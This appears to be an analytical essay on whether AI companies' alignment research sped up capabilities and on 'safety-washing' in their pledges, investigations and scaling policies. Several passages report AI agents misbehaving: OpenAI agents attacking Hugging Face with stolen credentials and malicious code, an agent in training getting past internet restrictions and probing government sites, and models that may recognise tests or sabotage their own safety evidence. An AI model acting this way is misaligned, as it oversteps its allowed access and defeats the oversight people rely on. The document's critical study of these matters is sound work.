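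This trade-off is acceptable to a developer that only wants better monitors, but not to one that hopes to certify a model by understanding it. In April 2025 Amodei urged DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. By the end of that year DeepMind's interpretability team no longer had fully explaining how a model works as its main goal, although "understanding" remains one of the four arguments for safety in the company's agenda.

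## Calling capability research alignment research

The critics so far have mostly accepted that the developers' alignment research is alignment research, and asked whether it is enough. Richard Ngo (2026) disputes the label in *What just happened?*, arguing that people working on "alignment" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic built much of what made AI commercially successful, until the distinction between alignment and capability research lost most of its meaning. Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and says he did no better there than the people he criticises.

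Safety researchers at the companies often justified their work by saying it would advance alignment more than capabilities. Ngo complains that people who set out to do this did the opposite, found reasons to think otherwise, and rarely criticised one another for it. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to estimate effects on that scale.

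### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Around 2018, researchers had three related proposals for scalable oversight: Geoffrey Irving's debate; Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, which combines many systems that imitate people into a more capable one; and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge harder tasks. According to Ngo, all three men then worked mainly on engineering RLHF, first in toy environments and later on language models, work that led to InstructGPT. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same.

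Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed models capable enough to discuss human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the push inside the company and Irving supported it.

WebGPT, a GPT model that could browse the internet, followed in 2021. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest, and several researchers motivated by alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. In the comments, a researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling colleagues at the time that the honesty argument was obviously bad.

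### DeepMind and Anthropic

Irving moved to DeepMind, where in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led the development of the chatbot Sparrow, whose RLHF training DeepMind presented as a way to improve alignment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said people had not found the raw models compelling to talk to. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he said.

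Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning. Ngo thinks this argument was insincere, because researchers at all three companies scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning to them. That inference is weak, since someone could reasonably think that a language model with some reinforcement learning is safer than an agent trained by reinforcement learning from scratch.

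Anthropic's first paper described training a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant as a direct attack on the alignment problem. Ngo objects that Anthropic invented the assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. Anthropic then moved from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to Constitutional AI, and Ngo says that the principled methods for people to check AI that were supposed to follow RLHF essentially never arrived. He also thinks "harmless" often meant politically inoffensive, and counts three of the six kinds of harm listed in a later Anthropic paper as ideological.

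Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT and for its early interpretability research, but he sees the same pattern in two of its current projects. He thinks scalable oversight may soon supply training data for tasks that no program can score, which would improve today's models without making it possible to oversee much more capable ones. He also thinks automated alignment research may itself cause the early speed-up in capability research that Lermen expected. He suggests if such a project had existed a few years earlier, it could easily have invented reasoning models.

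### The overhang argument

Much of this work relied on the argument that using up "overhangs" now makes later progress slower and therefore safer. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as computing power, that would let AI improve suddenly once somebody learned to use it.

Suppose that computing power doubles every year. After ten doublings, AI is close enough to being dangerous that useful safety research is possible, and after 14 it can take over. A new training technique advances AI as much as four doublings.

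| Case | Close to dangerous | Able to take over | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use the technique at once | Year 6 | Year 10 | 4 years |
| Companies first use it in year 10 | Year 10 | Year 10 | None |
| They use it at once, and its success attracts enough money for two doublings a year | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |

In the first case, early progress has no downside and gives researchers four years with nearly dangerous systems. In the third case, they get two such years, but the world has only five years to prepare instead of ten. The argument is strongest if early success does not attract much more investment. Ngo points out that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

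He also objects that people can use the argument to justify speeding up any input. Someone improving algorithms can assume that hardware will limit progress, and someone raising money can assume that ideas will. Others have worked on visas for AI researchers or considered starting a large European AI project. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limit is always whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to work on. If they speed up every input, no bottleneck is left to slow progress later.

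Many of the same people now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very rapidly on existing hardware through better software. Ngo says that in that case, their work to reduce a hardware overhang only made the acceleration come sooner.

A commenter answered that a software-driven acceleration would still be slower with less hardware, so starting it earlier would make it more gradual. Another replied that the acceleration now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, which would be about the worst time to try to use up the overhang. A defender of the argument also conceded that impressive demonstrations can undermine it by attracting more money for hardware. Both sides agree that early work brings dangerous AI closer, but disagree about whether the extra time near the dangerous level is worth it.

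### How much RLHF mattered

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, had already defended the RLHF work he did at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Before then, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He argued that researchers need a working version of this simple method before they can study its failures, such as a model that misleads its judges, and that debate and similar proposals need the same machinery. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous. He does not count all RLHF research as alignment research, and thinks each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

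Christiano also thought RLHF had made little difference commercially, because imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and because others would have adopted RLHF anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over about three years, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

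Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed strongly. He regarded RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an investment of about $10 billion. Christiano replied that the last model OpenAI tuned on examples differed only modestly from its first RLHF successor. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how good the models had become. He thought people would probably have noticed when GPT-4 came out, and that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without the earlier research.

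Ngo sides with Habryka and cites people's preference for InstructGPT over a far larger GPT-3. He adds that the larger model had already been trained on examples, but that isn't in the sentence he quotes from OpenAI. If it was plain GPT-3, the result cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation, because InstructGPT was trained with both. Beth Barnes pointed out that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to the people who rated it, and Ngo accepted that correcting for this might greatly shrink its advantage. His other example is Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which he says had no RLHF and gave "fairly unhinged" answers. Researchers could settle the technical question by training one model both ways and asking users to compare the results blind, but this would not show how long ChatGPT would have taken to appear without Christiano's work.

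### Replies from people doing the work

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the most detailed replies to Ngo. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and if those choices had made things worse, he ought to change course. But he wanted a more careful account of the benefits. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably help sell AI, and Marks did not think this was a decisive objection to alignment work. He also defended starting with RLHF. If debate seemed to work, researchers who had never tried the simpler method could not tell whether the gain came from debate or just from the human labels.

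Marks thought things could easily be worse, with models as capable as today's willing to do far more damage, reasoning without leaving readable text, or useless for work that nobody can score automatically. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of this to luck rather than safety work. Marks accepted that the distinction matters, but neither had a way to measure how much was luck.

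Another commenter argued that companies will solve problems that hurt their business anyway, so solving them sooner gives the world no extra time. On this view, safety researchers should work on problems that companies do not yet notice. Someone replied that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for the world to pause until it is solved.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, agreed with much of Ngo's account but doubted that people could follow his advice. In early 2023 his group discussed giving language models space to write out their thinking, along with other ways to make them better agents. The group published none of this because it looked like easy capability progress. It got no credit for holding back, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit also pointed out that Ngo's example of integrity,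 Daniel Kokotajlo, has an audience largely because he worked at OpenAI before leaving to warn about it. Kulveit argued that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo, who never joined OpenAI, would have been hard to notice.

Ngo answered that communities that give credit for restraint will do better in the long run, even if they stay small, and that he was mainly trying to reach a few potential leaders. He conceded that his own audience and savings came partly from OpenAI. One reader suggested that researchers publish an encrypted fingerprint of each dangerous idea and reveal the idea once others had found it. Another had considered this, but thought that proving the idea was good would take too much work. Kulveit's group has since found more funding, but he still thinks it is hard to credit people for work they chose not to do.

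### Facts and motives

Ngo's history contains several kinds of claim, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What would help to settle it | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers developed methods behind all three companies' chatbots | Papers, code and colleagues' accounts | Ngo names people and projects; the replies mostly accept this |
| RLHF was essential to ChatGPT's success | The same model trained with and without it | Christiano and Ngo disagree |
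| Alignment researchers brought powerful AI much closer | Knowing what would have happened without them | Christiano guesses a few days for his own work; one commenter allows up to 24–48 months for the whole community |
| They were rationalising | Arguments that changed to suit their interests | Suggestive in some cases, contested in most |

Ngo's best evidence about motive concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Ngo remembers him arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang, and later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. More chips would enlarge that overhang. This shows that the argument did not guide Altman's decisions, but it is weak evidence about the motives of Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory at a small nonprofit. A commenter cited such departures as evidence against Ngo's account. Ngo replied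 that people get less out of working at a leading company after a few years, so they may leave even if prestige first drew them there.

Ngo had presented Amodei as unwilling to hold back even a paper on scaling laws (how performance improves with size) that helped persuade academics that AGI was plausible. He withdrew the claim after commenters cited evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months, and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the companies, had praised a follow-up to the first paper on RLHF for language models because its researchers measured where the method broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

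The argument became more personal in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control within three years and said that joining did not endorse OpenAI's safety practices. Ngo objected that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to act with less integrity. In the discussion, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had not previously said so in public. This partly supports Ngo's complaint that researchers kept quiet, though it suggests they did so because of a contract as well as timidity.

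### Testing for differential benefit

Nobody in the discussion proposed a test that would settle whether a project helps alignment more than capabilities. Participants mentioned the statistical criterion of Ren and colleagues, but it compares benchmark scores and does not measure how much a project speeds up AI progress. One commenter preferred to ask whether alignment would be better or worse at today's level of capability if the safety community had never existed. That is close to the right question, but nobody can observe what would have happened without that community.

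Marks asks himself whether he would be glad for every developer to have his results. This test helps detect research that mainly gives one company an advantage, but RLHF would have passed, since OpenAI published the method and its rivals adopted it. Marks also said he now publishes less, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable.

Ngo suggested classifying work by its distance from the problem. Type 1 attacks the hard parts of alignment directly, type 2 helps produce more type 1 work, and type 3 helps produce more type 2 work. By his account, amplification theory was type 1, Christiano's work at OpenAI was presented as type 2, and Amodei's scaling was presented as type 3. If each step has a 50% chance of leading to the next, a type 3 project has a 25% chance of producing any type 1 research, but it affects capabilities immediately. The scheme shows how many assumptions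 a justification needs, but Ngo calls it blunt, and people could disagree about a project's type.

He also wants researchers to choose as if many others would copy their choice. A commenter applied the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that if everyone worried about AI left the companies, only people who weren't worried would build it.

Ngo's most practical proposal is that people state in advance what would change their minds, and then say publicly when it has happened. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly declared that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, its staff could have reacted when it did. A company starting an automated alignment project could likewise publish how much faster it expects its safety and capability teams to work, and what ratio between the two speedups would make it stop. The company would still be judging itself, but outsiders could compare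 the result with the forecast and would not have to guess what would have happened without the project.

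## Safety documents as reputation

Ngo objects to how companies label their research. Critics use a broader term, safety-washing, for presenting ordinary capability or publicity work as progress on safety. It is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a company look better for the environment than it is. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) proposed the word to alignment researchers on LessWrong, though one reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Ren and colleagues later used it more narrowly, for capability gains that companies report as safety gains.

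Scholl's main example was the oil company Chevron, which by one hostile account spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. He also mentioned the hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care about it, but hotels might care less if water were cheaper. So safety-washing can be useful, and even honest. His AI example was a company that trained models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

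Critics who apply the word to safety agendas make three separate accusations: that the documents are publicity and bind nobody, that companies do not deliver the resources they promise, and that developers choose what outsiders may examine and how to describe the results.

### Documents that bind nobody

When Mowshowitz reviewed DeepMind's agenda in 2025, one reader replied that it was hard to know how seriously to take such documents. The reader accepted that the writers were sincere, but noticed that they never seemed to recommend anything drastically at odds with racing ahead, and thought the continuity assumption "rather convenient". The reader also suspected that if a published plan ever got in the way of building more capable models, the company would ignore it, find a loophole or amend it. The reader's instinct was to treat agendas as "nice-sounding non-binding PR".

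Companies do not present their agendas as binding, and researchers should be free to change direction when they learn something. Agendas can recommend inconvenient things, as Anthropic's does when it calls for not building the most powerful systems in a pessimistic scenario. But Anthropic decides for itself which scenario it is in. Frontier safety frameworks do contain commitments, but companies have since weakened some of them.

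OpenAI's charter is a better test, because keeping one of its promises could have badly hurt the company's business. According to Tech Brew, which summarized a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, Amodei had argued for a clause that would require OpenAI to stop competing with any developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. The clause was his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had a veto over any merger with such a developer. If that is right, readers of the charter could not have known that an investor could block one of its main promises. The account relies on notes by Amodei, who now runs a competitor, and Tech Brew reports it second-hand.

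### A fifth of the computing power

The best-documented broken promise is OpenAI's pledge, made when it launched Superalignment in July 2023, to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its quarterly compute budgets had never come close to that amount and that senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

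That source also said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave Kahn three possible readings. If 100 units is the work that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do in a year, the readings compare as follows:

| Reading of the pledge | Due by May 2024 | Due by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year for four years | 17 units | 80 units |
| 5% a year for four years | 4 units | 20 units |
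| 1–2% a year for three years, and the rest in the fourth | 1–2 units | 20 units |

The most generous reading would give the team four times as much computing power as the others. The last reading would require only a small share of OpenAI's computing power if its capacity grew quickly. With capacity doubling every year, the 14 to 17 units left for the fourth year would come out of 800, or about 2% of that year's total. OpenAI could then have kept the literal promise without ever giving much more than 2% of its computing power to the work. Tech Brew reports the *New Yorker*'s finding that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same total, it would fall short on two of the readings but not on the third.

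In 2024 a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its pledge of computing resources for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", which is a much broader purpose. One critic pointed out that the reply also hid that the percentage applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI could wait until 2027 to use it.

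By the time of Kahn's report, the Superalignment team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had left that May, and OpenAI had moved the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, to other research groups. CNN (2024) quoted Leike as saying he had disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models.

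Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win it more computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. On the first account, the team lost a power struggle, while on the second, OpenAI never properly supported the pledge.

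OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman publicly agreed that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would emphasize testing the models they were developing over theories about making future ones safe. A spokesperson told CNN that spreading the team across the company would help OpenAI meet its superalignment goals. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took that possibility seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people building models may have more influence. But a disbanded team has no budget in the accounts, so the change also made the pledge harder to check.

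### Who decides what outsiders see

A LessWrong contributor argued in September 2026 that the alignment community was far too lenient with developers. The contributor thought the companies used "scope control", deciding what outside evaluators may examine, and "frame control", deciding how the public hears about the results. The contributor also thought people trusted the companies partly because their employees were pleasant and had caused little harm so far, and compared this to a developer trusting a model because it seems to have a good personality and does well on safety benchmarks.

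The outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is the best evidence that developers control the scope of such investigations. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, examine the agents' records. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. Critics objected that the misbehaviour had started earlier and continued later, and that the investigators had to answer a fixed list of seven questions, none about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

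The investigators could not query the main model involved either. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it. One commenter suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets, but offered no evidence. The records were also too long to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. The model reading the record failed to make clear that this was malicious, and a second copy the investigators consulted suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

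These are serious limits, but the public knows about them mainly because the investigators published them. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions (quoted in the blog beSpacific, 2026). The LessWrong contributor wanted outside evaluators to refuse work in which a developer sets the scope without disclosing this. The Hugging Face investigation meets that standard, at least for the dates. It does not meet the stricter standard some commenters proposed, which would give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the officials who investigate American plane crashes.

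The evidence for frame control is thinner. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as the outside investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some information was still undisclosed, and a critic complained that OpenAI had quoted almost nothing of what the agents were thinking, unlike the investigators, who quoted a good deal. The LessWrong contributor gave a 50% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would prevent any more such escapes in training for about a year, and expected them to present a year without escapes as progress in alignment. Stronger barriers around the models would produce the same result even if the models were no better aligned, so judging the claim would require knowing what the company had changed.

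### What bad motives would show

The arguments in a safety agenda could be right even if a company published it only to improve its image. DeepMind's assumption that progress will be continuous is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but whether it is true depends on how AI develops. In the comments on Mowshowitz's review, one reader defended the assumption as reasonable but said that nobody should rely on it in a safety case. The reader who suspected a publicity motive agreed, although the two had not agreed about motives.

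A company's motives matter more when readers have to take its word. Anyone can examine an argument about amplified oversight, but only the company knows how much computing power it gave a team, or what happened outside the period an investigator was assigned to review. Readers who have reason to doubt the company's honesty therefore have reason to doubt its claims about such things.

Suspicion of motives can also be selective, and it is weak evidence about which approach to alignment will work. In one LessWrong exchange, a commenter argued that people have a motive to believe ordinary machine learning will solve alignment, since it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid, prestigious jobs at AI companies without feeling guilty. The reply was that someone could just as easily accuse theorists of choosing their approach because it offers a pleasant research job at a nonprofit, away from the fierce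 competition in machine learning.

Calling agendas safety-washing may discourage companies from publishing them. Mowshowitz thought that sharing a plan was much better than keeping it private, which was much better than having none. After he cited earlier GPT models as sudden jumps, a reply on behalf of DeepMind's team said that these fell well within the team's definition of continuity, and that its approach was meant to handle larger ones. Outsiders learned this about the continuity assumption only because DeepMind had written it down. Another reader thought official documents also make certain dangers respectable to discuss, particularly in government, and so can influence policy even if the company ignores its own documents.

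Alignment researchers had argued about something similar in the comments on Scholl's post. Hendrycks said he had introduced a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces extinction risk. A critic expected it to increase safety-washing, because almost any paper can claim some remote connection, and people who had never thought about safety would feel pressure to invent one. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that researchers were already making such claims privately to funders, and that a written claim at least gives critics something specific to attack. The questionnaire seems likely both to increase safety-washing and to make claims easier to criticize, and which effect is larger depends on whether anyone reads the answers.

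The LessWrong contributor accepted that public pressure might make companies more secretive, especially if it fell mainly on the more open ones. By the contributor's account, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The contributor wanted public ratings to penalise companies that don't publish a framework or disclose incidents, which would reduce the benefit of staying silent.

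Many critics also distinguish the people who write safety documents from the people who control budgets. Leike is the clearest case, because he resigned when he thought the company wasn't supporting the agenda he had helped to write. His sincerity makes the agenda more credible as a statement of what its authors believed, but it also makes the company's promise look worse, since even a team leader with Sutskever's backing could not get the company to keep it.

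### Actions that cost something

The LessWrong contributor thought essays, reports and unbinding statements should no longer count as signs of good conduct, and listed actions that should, with the strongest evidence of good faith first. The probabilities are the contributor's estimates that at least one leading company will take each action within a year:

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consistently support an American bill for a pause within three years, conditional on international agreement | 1% |
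| Spend more than 1% of training compute on drawing out what models can do, and keep a sixfold safety buffer on thresholds in outside tests | 5% |
| Give up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% |
| Increase funding for the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, more than a hundredfold | 30% |
| Publish an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it | 20% |
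| Back a law that binds the company against its commercial interests and that it had publicly opposed | 40% |
| Support the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress | 60% |

If the estimates were independent, the chance of seeing at least one of the top three actions would be only about 15%. The estimates are one person's guesses, and some of the actions are debatable as tests. A company might sincerely think the Kill Switch Act is a bad law, or that a small industry forum could not usefully spend a hundred times as much.

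The idea behind the list is sound, because an action is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be much less likely to take it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, meaning it would give up something important for safety. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would publish a safety agenda, a company that publishes one is only 51% likely to be sincere. If 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of insincere ones would let evaluators publish without the company's approval, a company that does so is 89% likely to be sincere.

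None of the seven actions is a pause in a company's own training, though several developers had already carried out such pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some internal use of Astra and delayed its release. Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, called this "an expensive and meaningful response". He put the computing cost of the initial investigation at about $7 million and thought the greater loss was the work teams had to drop. OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" (September 2026) that it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

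A larger pause followed in September, after an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that OpenAI would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported in "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites" that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

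These pauses are the best evidence against the view that developers' safety language is only publicity, since a company that cared only about its image could have published another essay instead. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do without a scandal. Each came after the company's models had broken out of a test or into someone else's systems, when lawyers and customers would also have wanted it to stop. The LessWrong contributor cited a complaint that Anthropic announced its pause two weeks after OpenAI. A pause prompted by a worrying internal result would be stronger evidence, but outsiders might never hear of it. They also can't tell whether OpenAI's additional safeguards were adequate. By November OpenAI was reporting test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least part of the September pause had ended.

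### What outsiders can test

A promise is easier to check if the company states the amount, the dates, what counts towards it and who will verify it. OpenAI could have promised five units a year for work on a published list of projects, with an auditor reporting every July. It could have set a lower figure, but everybody would have known by the first report whether it was keeping its promise.

Without an auditor, outsiders depend on employees to reveal a broken promise about resources. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their company shares. OpenAI's standard exit agreement let it take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. After Vox reported this, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it and he would have it changed. When a company has a rule like this, silence from former employees is poor evidence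 that it has kept its promises.

Outsiders cannot test whether a safety document will restrain a company until safety and profit visibly conflict. They can more easily learn the limits of an investigation, if the investigators are allowed to publish them, but they cannot know what the investigators would have found beyond those limits. They also cannot know the private motives of executives and researchers, who may be unsure of those motives themselves.

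One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested defining the problem as research whose mistakes tend to favour the company, whether or not anyone intends it, which avoids some of this difficulty. Outsiders can check for that pattern. If a company's safety reports contained 20 errors that were equally likely to go either way, and 17 made the company look better, the chance of a split at least that favourable without any bias would be about 0.1%. But it is hard to find errors that could have gone either way. The elicitation errors that Stein-Perlman found in capability tests don't qualify, because even an honest tester's elicitation errors nearly always make a model look weaker.

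## Which criticisms later documents answer

Developers rewrote several of their safety documents in 2025 and 2026, in some cases after years of criticism. A company can satisfy a critic on paper and change nothing else, so judging a revision takes three questions:

1. Did the text change after the criticism, in the direction the critic asked for?
2. Does the company acknowledge the critics, or at least their argument?
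3. Did the company's practice change too?

A company has met a criticism if both its text and its practice changed as the critic asked. It has partly met the criticism if only one of them changed, or if both changed less than the critic asked. It may also concede the point without having a remedy, or reverse course and move further from what the critic wanted. Evidence that the critics influenced a change doesn't affect the verdict.

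The influence of outside criticism is hard to establish, because companies also respond to accidents, laws, customers and their own test results. Stephen Casper wanted interpretability researchers to compare their tools with simpler methods, and DeepMind's team later made that comparison a rule. The rule answers his criticism, but DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders are enough to explain the change.

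### Inclinations, and an argument that uses them

Campos complained in 2023 that Anthropic's policy hardly discussed misalignment, and Stein-Perlman found in 2025 that the company's safety claims did not rest on its alignment tests. Anthropic has since replaced the documents they criticised.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out hidden sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic mainly had in mind systems used inside AI companies, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. The policy recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that it won't carry out this kind of sabotage. At first the argument can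 rest on the system's limited capabilities, but later it would probably also need evidence that the system is not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting without being detected.
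- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will probably do little harm.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the unnoticed, pervasive kind.
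- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, its examination of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. Its argument therefore now relies partly on tests of what models are inclined to do, which Stein-Perlman had found missing.

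Anthropic's reasons are probably not independent. A model that recognises tests could look good in its alignment assessment, and if its predecessors recognised tests too, the reassuring record of earlier models has the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues warned about this kind of shared flaw. The limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes and that inclinations change suddenly with scale. The second is close to what Soares and Mowshowitz had warned of.

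The report also partly meets a broader demand for an overall argument that a company's systems are safe. The Future of Life Institute, like Campos, wanted such an argument to include a number. Anthropic states the likelihoods in its claims in words, which can stand for a wide range of numbers. Suppose that a model with unnoticed, pervasive misalignment would always attempt a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of such misalignment and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards stop 70% of attempts, the remaining risk is 0.3%. If the words mean 5% and 55%, which also fits ordinary English, the risk is about 2.3%, more than seven times as high.

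Anthropic also included a review of the risk assessment written by its own model, Claude. In version 3.0, Anthropic had warned that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider that the AI may have manipulated much of the evidence. Claude's review can catch errors, but it can't establish whether Claude is trustworthy.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki called for developers to build up safety cases step by step for more capable AI, and the company published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for a training run is harder to make than one for a finished model, because part of it has to be ready before anyone can test the model.

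### The pledge to pause

Critics have complained that frontier safety frameworks don't bind anyone, but Anthropic has since loosened its own. Its first policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 replaced that pledge in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, called the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

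Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
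- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe. The chance that all four can is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so in most cases Anthropic would have made no promise to delay. Campos had objected to clauses that let a company exceed its own limits when less careful rivals might win, and version 3.0 turned that exception into the ordinary case.

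Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons. It had hoped that crossing a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was unclear whether its models had crossed one. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. However, the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected later models to need some safeguards that one company might be unable to build. For example, the research institute RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

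Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour. Its main argument is that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic gave up a promise because keeping it might one day be harmful. It could instead have kept the promise and specified what evidence would release the company from it.

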